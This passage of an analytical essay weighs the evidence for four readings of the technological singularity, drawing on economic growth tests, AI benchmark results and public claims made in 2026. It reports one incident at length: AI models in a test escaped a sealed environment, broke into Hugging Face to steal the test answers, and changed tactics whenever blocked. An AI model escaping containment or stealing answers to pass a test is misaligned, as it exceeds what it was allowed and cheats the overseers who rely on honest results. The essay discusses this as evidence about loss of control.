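The definition "humans can no longer control events" also doesn't specify which humans. If the owners of one company commanded a superhuman AI that obeyed them perfectly, they would have more control than anyone in history, so the definition, taken literally, would not apply. But about eight billion other people would have almost no control, and most would be as powerless as if the AI had taken over for itself.

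Humanity as a whole has seldom controlled events. Nobody decided that the Industrial Revolution should happen, and humanity has no procedure for making such decisions that would make it an agent on List's account. But factories, armies and tax offices needed people's work, so enough people acting together could halt any of them by withholding it. If control means this ability, people lose it when no group, however large and well organised, could still stop the process. A general strike would have stopped the factories of 1850 within days, but Critch's automated companies could keep running through one.

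## What evidence each reading calls for

An observation can matter a great deal on one reading of the singularity and hardly at all on another. For example, if a general strike failed to stop a group of automated companies, that would be strong evidence that people had lost control. It would be poor evidence of a single superhuman mind, because the companies could keep running with many minds in charge, or none.

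### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A wet street is evidence of rain in most towns, but not in a town that washes its streets every morning. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that one AI model, working without help from people or other systems, solves a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for a century. The single-mind claim is that an artificial mind far more capable than any human now exists. The process claim is that a self-reinforcing acceleration of the whole economy has begun. Suppose also that each claim is true in 100 of 1,000 equally likely cases. All the numbers in the table are invented.

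| Claim | Problem solved, if the claim is true | Problem solved, if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mind | 90 of 100 cases | 90 of 900 cases | 9 | 10% | 50% |
| Process | 20 of 100 cases | 160 of 900 cases | About 1.1 | 10% | 11% |

The model solves the problem in 180 cases. A far superhuman mind exists in half of them, so the chance that the single-mind claim is true rises from 10% to 50%. The economy is accelerating in only 20 of the 180, or 11%, because a proof in pure mathematics does little to speed up farms, factories and hospitals.

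The result depends heavily on how often lesser systems could solve the same problem. If specialised programs that are poor at everything else solved it in 360 of the 900 cases without a superhuman mind, the probability of the single-mind claim would rise only to 20%. A second solution from the same model would add less evidence than the first, because whatever explained the first success would probably explain the second.

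The next table applies the rule to all four readings. They are not rivals, so evidence for one need not count against another.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it | What looks like support but is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mind | One system does better work than whole research organisations in many unrelated fields | The best work keeps requiring large groups whose members have different abilities | A record score in one field, or more work from more copies |
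| Society | Groups of people and AI far surpass both their best member and human institutions without AI | One agent with the same computing power matches every group | A large number of AI agents in use |
| Process | Productivity growth keeps rising in many industries, and the gains speed up further research | Growth stays at its old rate for decades while AI keeps improving | One good quarter, an investment boom or cheaper computing |
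| Effect | Forecasts that used to hold for years fail within months, even those of insiders, or determined attempts to stop a system fail | Forecasts stay as accurate as before, and people can still halt what they want to halt | Surprise among people who were not paying attention |

The items in the last column are about as likely whether the reading is true or false. For example, a company can run a million agents that never exchange a message, and most people were surprised by the first chatbots because they hadn't followed the research.

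### The signs Vinge expected

Vinge listed signs of an approaching singularity in 1993, but he didn't say which reading each one supports. One was that automation would take over more and more higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. This fits the process reading best, because the feedback loop gets stronger as machines do more of the work inside it. But machines have replaced skilled people before without any singularity. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, until mechanical calculators ended that trade. The sign is therefore weak evidence unless automation reaches research or spreads much faster than before.

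Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. In the mid-1960s he had found it easy to think of ideas that would take decades to catch on, but by 1993 the delay seemed to be about eighteen months. This is mainly evidence for the society reading, since it concerns communication among many minds. Vinge admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age, though he thought he saw the effect in other people too. Better communication could also spread ideas faster without making anyone's ideas better.

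Vinge expected other creative people to come to share the difficulty science fiction writers had in seeing past the near future. He had already heard comic book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. This difficulty supports the effect reading, although it may reflect the demands of fiction more than the state of the world. He also expected the singularity to loom larger until the idea became commonplace. Widespread talk of the singularity is poor evidence for any reading, because a fashion or a stock market bubble would produce the same talk.

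The singularity would probably arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution. If it began unexpectedly in one laboratory, that would support the single-mind reading. Vinge thought that if networked processors were everywhere, our devices as a whole might seem to wake suddenly, which would fit the society reading better. Neither sign would give much warning, since he imagined the post-human era beginning within a month or two of the event, or even a day or two.

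Vinge said a levelling-off of computer hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign that no singularity was coming, but hardware kept improving. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, according to a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017). Individual chips may have gained speed more slowly in the last decade of that period, but parallel computing and better software seem to have made up for it. This continued improvement favours Vinge's view only slightly, because growing research budgets could have kept hardware improving even if machines never learned to design it.

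### Can information replace everything else?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, published the final version of the article as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He treats the singularity as a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth, which is a version of the process reading. In the opening pages reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near, but that his tests could give early warning of it.

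The tests start from the fact that an economy can't run on information alone. People also need food, and nearly everything other than information requires labour, energy and materials. Cheap information can therefore make growth explode only if it can replace those other things.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If information becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, and firms respond by using 1.25% more of it relative to everything else, the elasticity is 1.25. As information gets cheaper, firms spend a growing share of their money on it if the elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1.

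For example, suppose information makes up 10% of a firm's costs and its relative price then halves ten times. With an elasticity of 1.25, its share of costs rises to about 39%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share falls to about a third of 1%. In the second case, information is almost free, but further improvements hardly matter because nearly all the firm's costs are for other things.

If the elasticity stays above 1, growth accelerates. Information capital, such as computers and software, becomes a larger share of what goes into production, so its rapid improvement contributes more to total growth. Faster growth then lets the economy produce more information capital. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years, although the rate of technical improvement never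 changed.

In this simulation, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, yet their wages grow faster and faster, by 200% a year in year 80. Falling wages would therefore not be a sign of this kind of singularity. But the simulation treats all workers as alike. If machines could fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of machines, while skilled wages would soar.

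Nordhaus also considers whether consumers might shift their spending towards the goods that are improving fastest. In American data from 1929 to 2012, goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by roughly 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift towards these goods could only raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so unbounded growth has to come from production.

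### Six tests and their dates

Nordhaus's 2017 draft has six tests of production, all based on data for the United States.

| What he tested | Expected before a singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labour and capital | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish reliably from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | A peak in the 1950s, and 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
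| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Slowly falling since 1960 | Failed |
| Information's share of the capital stock | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Passed |
| Productivity outside information technology | Accelerating, if statistics miss improvements in computing | No broad acceleration | Failed |

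The last test addresses the objection, common in Silicon Valley, that official figures miss digital progress. If computers were improving much faster than statisticians realised, the industries that use them should have shown unexplained productivity gains, but they hadn't.

Nordhaus got his dates by extending the two trends that passed his tests. He defines the singularity as the time when growth exceeds 20% a year, which happens in his simulation when capital's share of income passes 80%. At its recent pace, that share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach 80%. Housing and measurement errors could account for much of the rise in capital's share.

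The later version uses a slightly different list and, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, tests whether capital is getting much cheaper and whether wages are accelerating. Outside computing, the price of capital was falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing. Robin Hanson emphasises in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, which is worse than a slow change in the predicted direction.

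How much these results count against a singularity depends on how suddenly it would arrive. If growth had to build up over decades, as in Nordhaus's simulation, the failed tests are substantial evidence that no singularity was close in 2014. But if AI improved itself within months inside one company, the economic record beforehand would look much the same with or without a coming singularity, so the tests would be little evidence either way. Nordhaus's data also end before language models became useful, and straight-line extrapolation is a poor way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate.

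A commenter on the forum post makes a more moderate case for taking slow growth seriously. Periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so a slow period makes it more likely that the next few decades will be slow too. The commenter guesses that this adds at least 20 to 40 years to a forecast such as Roodman's, which doesn't account for the clustering. Another participant warns against trusting Nordhaus's model more than Roodman's because, although Nordhaus's includes more economic theory, Roodman's allows for random shocks.

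### Two kinds of explosion

Economists also disagree about how extreme the acceleration could be. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a specific date, which makes it a finite-time singularity. They place Kurzweil in the first group and Vinge in the second, although Vinge's 1993 paper predicts ever faster progress without saying that anything becomes infinite.

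A Type I explosion could follow if machines did every task in producing goods. Output would then equal A × K, where K is the amount of capital and A is the level of technology. Suppose a fifth of output goes into new capital and no capital wears out. Capital then grows by 5% a year when A is 0.25, by 10% when A is 0.5, and by 20% when A is 1. Steady technical progress is enough to make growth accelerate, as it was in Nordhaus's simulation.

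Full automation of research could produce the Type II explosion. Machines would find ideas that raised output, the extra output would pay for more machines, and existing ideas would make new ones easier to find. In a real economy, some limit would interrupt this growth before the date when the equation predicts infinite output, as it would for the other equations of this kind.

Full automation may not be necessary. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output still becomes infinite if new ideas raise it strongly enough. But this requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that people still have to do will limit output.

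Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, add the less dramatic possibility that AI might raise the growth rate once and leave it there. The Industrial Revolution did this, raising growth from near zero to over 2% a year. The early years of such a one-time increase could look just like the start of a growth explosion, so a few years of faster growth could not show which had begun.

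### A superhuman mind in a slow economy

Aghion and colleagues also model a machine that improves its own intelligence without limit. They divide work into cognitive and physical tasks, and the machine becomes unboundedly good at the cognitive ones. If physical tasks are essential, output may increase only modestly. Output explodes if the machine also finds ways to improve physical work at an explosive rate, but the laws of physics might prevent that.

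Aghion and colleagues discuss three kinds of bottleneck. Some essential tasks may resist automation. New ideas may become harder to find, in which case AI may improve the search without changing which ideas are there to be found. And some essential technologies may improve slowly even when machines do all the work. When they wrote, computers had become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants had become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get.

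Faster invention could also weaken the incentive to invent. If products became obsolete almost as soon as they appeared, investors would earn little from research that still needed people, so that research might stop.

Slow economic growth is weak evidence against a superhuman mind. Such a mind could exist for years while the economy grew at its usual pace, held back by the time it takes to build power plants, get building permits and run clinical trials.

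The bottlenecks also make an economic acceleration hard to detect in its early stages. Charles Jones, one of the three, calls them "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Similarly, a falling price of AI shows that one ingredient of growth has become cheap, but not how much the economy can do with it.

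Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model of the effect of weak links suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). An extra 4% spread over 2026 to 2040 is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary booms and recessions would hide. The estimate assumes that weak links remain serious constraints, which many AI researchers doubt.

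### American growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is about twice the long-run average, but quarterly growth varies a great deal. It was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Another quarter above 4% could easily occur without any change in underlying growth, so the figure barely favours the process reading. Ten years at 4.3% would be stronger evidence, because the economy would grow by about 52%, compared with 22% at 2%.

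Even sustained growth of 4.3% would be far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, and the figure for the quarter is still uncertain. The first official estimate was 3.4%. Much of the revision came from new data on software prices, according to the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). When statisticians conclude that software was cheaper than they had thought, the same spending counts as more software, and measured output rises. Nordhaus meant his sixth test to catch such problems, but it needs many years of data from other industries.

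Investment bears more directly on Nordhaus's fifth test, which concerns information's share of the capital stock. He had found that computers and similar equipment were becoming a smaller part of the capital stock, even as software and other intellectual property grew. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%, while investment in housing fell by 3.3%. A few more years of investment like this could reverse the decline in computers' share.

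Building a data centre adds to economic output even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it. Investors would spend heavily whether they were right about AI or caught in a bubble. The two cases would differ in whether the industries that rent the computers became more productive afterwards.

Output per hour worked is therefore a better measure for the process reading than total output, which also rises when more people work or more buildings go up. Labour's share of income is useful too, because it should fall as capital's share rises. One year of data on either measure is weak evidence. On Nordhaus's figures, labour's share had been falling by only about half a percentage point a year, and ordinary swings in profits can easily hide a change that small. A steep fall in labour's share over a decade, together with faster productivity growth, would be much stronger evidence than either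 alone.

### New firms and unread proofs

Company data arrive sooner than national statistics. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports figures from Stripe, which processes online payments. From January 2026, the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, its biggest increase ever. The median business new to Stripe also earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

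The revenue figure makes it less likely that the new firms are just hobbies. But Stripe's data cover only its own customers, and its sign-ups would also rise if firms switched from its competitors. Census data analysed by the Nasdaq Economic Institute avoid that problem, and show that the number of one-person firms has risen 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes this to AI agents doing work that a founder would once have hired someone to do.

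If that is correct, AI has made it much easier to start a business alone. That supports the process reading a little, since new firms can spread new technology, but someone who leaves a job to do similar work alone adds little to total output. It is no better evidence for the society reading. A founder with five AI agents is a small society of people and machines, but counting such firms doesn't show that any of them can do more than an ordinary company. The flat figure for larger firms may even mean that some people now work with fewer others.

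Scientific output has grown more abruptly. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Results on that scale are much more likely if the model is better than most mathematicians at finding proofs. To that extent they support the single-mind reading, but they come only from mathematics, where a machine can work without laboratories or patients.

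For the process reading, the number of papers matters less than what people can do with them. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to understand the proofs. The same caution applies to any count of scientific papers or new hypotheses. If AI generates ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the growing backlog will be a sign of a bottleneck, because medicine and engineering will advance only as fast as the testing.

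The unread proofs are more relevant to the effect reading, because specialists have fallen behind in following their own subject. They are like Hutter's outsiders early in the speed-up. If the next collection of proofs arrives before they have finished this one, and later collections arrive even faster, they will never catch up. But mathematicians who can't keep up with a model's proofs haven't lost any control over the model, which OpenAI can still switch off.

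## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several leading figures in AI said publicly that the singularity had begun or was near. Few of them defined the word, and their critics often argued against a different claim, so it matters what each speaker meant.

### The declarations

Elon Musk was the first to make the claim, saying in January that "we have entered the singularity", as Kahn reports. He repeated it on X on 22 July and soon added that AI "is already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. That reason comes closest to the single-mind reading but is a much weaker claim, because Good's machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, rather than only in some, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces similar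 remarks by Musk back to 2017. Musk might well have repeated them whatever happened in 2026, so his statements are weak evidence that the singularity has begun.

Demis Hassabis was more cautious. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, he said on 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. His remark is therefore a forecast that the singularity is close, and it fits any of the four readings.

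Sam Altman told a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with his earlier account of gradual change. That account, Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, described several feedback loops. AI speeds up AI research, its economic value pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build the factories that make more robots. He called the first loop a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no AI was updating its own code without people. The essay treats the singularity as a distributed process, and Altman expected people to adapt so well that each new wonder would soon seem routine.

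Altman's essay and the podcast are hard to reconcile. In the essay, progress follows "one smooth curve" and the singularity happens bit by bit, but no moment on a smooth curve stands out. A year before Altman announced that the moment was now, the essay had also placed the event horizon in the past. He may think of the horizon as the start and the singularity as the period that follows, but he gives no test for either. His forecast that 2026 would bring systems that could find new insights did come true, as AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics.

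Many people connected Altman's podcast remark with an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier. In an internal test of hacking ability, with safety measures deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days. James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that AI had "slipped from our control". The models had done something OpenAI did not intend, but OpenAI could still shut them down. The incident was therefore not a loss of control on the effect reading, which requires that no group could stop the process.

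In a letter to investors on 19 August, the founders of Stripe announced their decision, based on business data, that "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). They called the term fuzzy and explained that they had simply seen long-run trends bend sharply, such as the rate at which people start companies. This treats the singularity as a distributed process, but the letter gives no threshold for how sharp the bend must be. FTAV's *The silicon god delusion* objects that the founders discuss only company formation, and asks whether the singularity is meant to be global or confined to North America, Stripe's main market.

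The founders also invited investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, nearly ten times its present size. At 3% growth a year, it would reach that size in under eighty years without any acceleration, so the figure means little without a date. Their announcement is perhaps best read as a planning assumption, which a firm can sensibly adopt even for a change it considers quite uncertain. They wrote that they had been "operating on that basis" since January, and they argued that a private company can steer better when the world is hard to predict. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) takes this to mean a stock market listing remains on hold.

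Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave the fullest argument. On 17 October he told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that the year had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 480*, he defines the singularity as the period when scientific and technological advances come faster than people can make sense of them. This definition covers only the part of the effect reading that concerns understanding. Clark told his audience that they still had important choices to make about AI, which implies that people had not yet lost control.

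His evidence included test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard questions from many subjects, the best score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, it rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94%. His most striking example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems from physicists around the world. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the physicists checked its supposed mistakes, they found that several were errors in their own answers, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

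The physicist Suvrat Raju, who commented on the results, knew of no individual who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI. This is good evidence that one model can outdo any single physicist on such problems. It is weaker evidence that the model can outdo physicists as a group, since together they had produced the problems and most of the correct answers. It also does little to show that Clark's own definition has been met, because the physicists understood their errors once they rechecked their calculations.

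Clark also drew on the society and process readings. He imagined the world's ten million scientists directing a billion virtual ones, or a hundred each. He cited an internal model in which fast progress and rapid adoption of AI raise US output to $44 trillion by 2030. From the current $30.77 trillion (Asianet Newsable, 2026), that would be a rise of 43% in about four years, or just over 9% a year. Nordhaus set his threshold at 20%, so even this extreme scenario would not be a singularity by his definition.

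In March, Evans and colleagues wrote that the intelligence explosion is "already here" in a "very real sense". They pointed to the debates inside reasoning models, to "centaurs" (people and AI systems that act together as one unit) and to agents that copy themselves to divide up a task. These are the parts that the society reading requires, but their existence doesn't show that any such group has made a leap in ability. In the same paper, Evans and colleagues described today's platforms for AI agents as "embryonic glimpses" of what they expect, which fits the evidence better.

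### The denials

Most of the denials came in late July, in response to Altman and Musk. Marcus complained that none of the speakers had defined the singularity, and then tried several definitions himself. He argued that people have not merged with computers, as Kurzweil expects them to, and that they have not lost control either, since a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To judge whether Good's machine had arrived, he used a list of ten achievements from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counted no more than two that AI could manage. He also noted that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again.

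Marcus sensibly answered a vague claim by trying one definition after another, but he left out the society reading. He also tested the process reading mainly by asking whether an age of abundance had arrived, although an acceleration could begin long before it made everyone rich.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made two objections in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). The first was that a model can't make itself smarter. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a better model takes another training run, which people have to start. This counts against the idea of a machine that rewrites its own mind as it works. But Good's machine only has to design a better successor, and a series of models can improve even if no model in it changes.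 Riemer and Peter's second objection is stronger. They say that people still direct the work, and METR found the same at Anthropic in October.

They also argued that human and machine intelligence do not fall on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and does very badly at others that any child can do. Later tests support this argument. Clark himself reported on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether another book would fit in a bookcase. People answered about 93% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, the best AI system, about 54%.

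Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he did not believe the threshold had been crossed and did not think Altman believed it either. He pointed out that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Later events weakened this objection without refuting it. METR credited AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and in October Clark moved his forecast for when full recursive self-improvement would become possible from 2028 to 2027.

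Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". His objection concerns what the word means, so no amount of rapid progress could answer it. Hybrid Horizons' *The Singularity Already Happened* reports that Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, calls the whole concept nonsense, and rapid progress could not answer that objection either.

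In October the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof, but the proof came 35 days later.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes are below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Nearly all mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but nobody could prove it for every x.

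On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof while working with Claude. Understanding AI reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the whole proof.

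In an account quoted at length on the blog thezvi, Alpöge says he chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had already worked together in a simplified setting, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Stepanov had long ago found a way to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis, using the fact that an equation can have the same solution several times over. There is no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. A sum over the first X numbers needs √X steps, so a sum over the first million needs a thousand.

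On this account, neither of them was the sole author. The account is one man's recollection, and his employer sells Claude, but he had little reason to play down his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics. He can't tell us how far either would have got alone.

For the single-mind reading, the proof is strong evidence that Claude is better than nearly all mathematicians at some of their hardest work, but Alpöge's guidance makes it weaker evidence of a mind far beyond any human. Another human may also have come close without using AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages, though by his own account it still has problems. If he can repair it, one person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a better example of a machine working by itself. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum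 computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark reports that a system built by the company Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it.

Supporters of the society reading can point to everyone else who contributed. The people who developed Lean and its library of checked mathematics made it possible to trust the result. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the work seems to build partly on a rival company's. But mathematicians have always built on one another's work, and by this standard almost every important proof would be evidence of a singularity. The society reading requires a group that does far better than its best member, which may have been Claude in this case, and nobody knows how much Claude needed the others.

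The pace of discovery gives the process reading some support. In May a language model resolved a fairly well-known problem for the first time, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and published its mass of proofs in October. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, 41 days after it began, with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. If the October result helped him, one AI discovery led to a greater one within six weeks. That would be a feedback loop, though so far only within mathematics. *Understanding AI* suggests that the skills involved resemble those needed to improve AI models, which would extend the loop beyond mathematics, but adds that nobody knows.

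The proof bears most directly on the effect reading, because it surprised so many forecasters. In July the Metaculus forecast was for a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was for 2035. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. One surprise can't refute a 10% forecast, but a nine-year error in a week-old forecast is large. Matt Schwartz, however, won $200 on a bet he had made in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026. After the announcement, one betting market's odds that P versus NP would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. The size of that change shows that the bettors had little idea how to estimate the odds in the first place.

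Mathematicians also don't yet understand the proof. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need nearly 600 days to read it. Within about a day, the checking programs established that it was correct, but they don't show why it works. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon. If they do, this gap in understanding will close, whereas Clark's definition requires a backlog that keeps growing.

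### A warning sign chosen in advance

After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Nobody could have picked it after the fact, because it had been the obvious example for decades. A run of successes on other problems may look more impressive than it is, because there are thousands of open problems, some of which happen to suit AI, and a company can publish the ones its model solves without mentioning the rest.

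Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. Such uranium is not weapons grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including building better AI.

That last step is the weakest. A model can use Lean to check a proof conclusively with little computing. A new idea for training AI may need weeks of computing to test, and a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better model. A sign chosen in advance can also turn out to be a poor one. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue did it and could do nothing else. Claude can do much more than prove theorems, so the proof is a more worrying sign than Deep Blue's victory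 was. But *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Banning the word

David Chalmers has proposed a test for whether a dispute is merely verbal. Both sides must stop using the disputed word. If they then no longer disagree about anything that was part of the original argument, they were arguing only about what the word means.

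Some of the disputes of 2026 almost disappear under this test. Musk said that AI was superhuman at many things, and Riemer and Peter said that it vastly exceeds us at some tasks. Without the word "singularity", it is hard to find a factual difference between those statements. Altman and Russell both accept that AI does not yet do AI research without people. Yampolskiy's definition is close to Clark's. He told Popular Science that once machines take over science and engineering, progress will be too fast to follow, and that experts in his own field no longer know the state of the art. He and Clark may disagree only about how much of the work machines must take over before the word "singularity" applies.

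Other disagreements survive, and future events could settle them.

| Question | One answer | Another answer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon outdo experts at nearly everything? | Altman: it is close | Marcus: most likely not this decade | Tests across many unrelated kinds of work by 2030 |
| How much will AI add to the US economy? | Clark: perhaps a third by 2030, on top of normal growth | Jones and Tonetti: 4% by 2040 | Output and productivity over several years |
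| Have people lost control of AI? | Barrat: it has already slipped away | Marcus: we can still shut it off | A determined attempt to shut down a widely used system |

Clark's answer on the economy comes from an extreme scenario, so he may not think it likely. But the two figures are so far apart that a few years of data should show which is more accurate.

People also disagree about what would happen if a laboratory automated its own research. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote talk at a machine learning conference, a Princeton computer scientist argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. People who expect AI to replace nearly all human work within a few years disagree, and some in Silicon Valley are hurrying to get rich before their skills lose value. This dispute is about facts, so the two sides could agree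 on a definition of the singularity and still give different career advice.

The argument about whether AI has goals is partly about words. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Fortune that a real singularity would require AI to set its own goals, which had not happened at Hugging Face. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything". Yet for several days, the models at Hugging Face changed tactics whenever something blocked them. If we also avoid the word "want", everyone can agree that the models persistently pursued an aim that people had given them. Whether a model would keep pursuing an aim after its owners withdrew that aim is a factual question, and the answer matters for control whatever people call the behavior.
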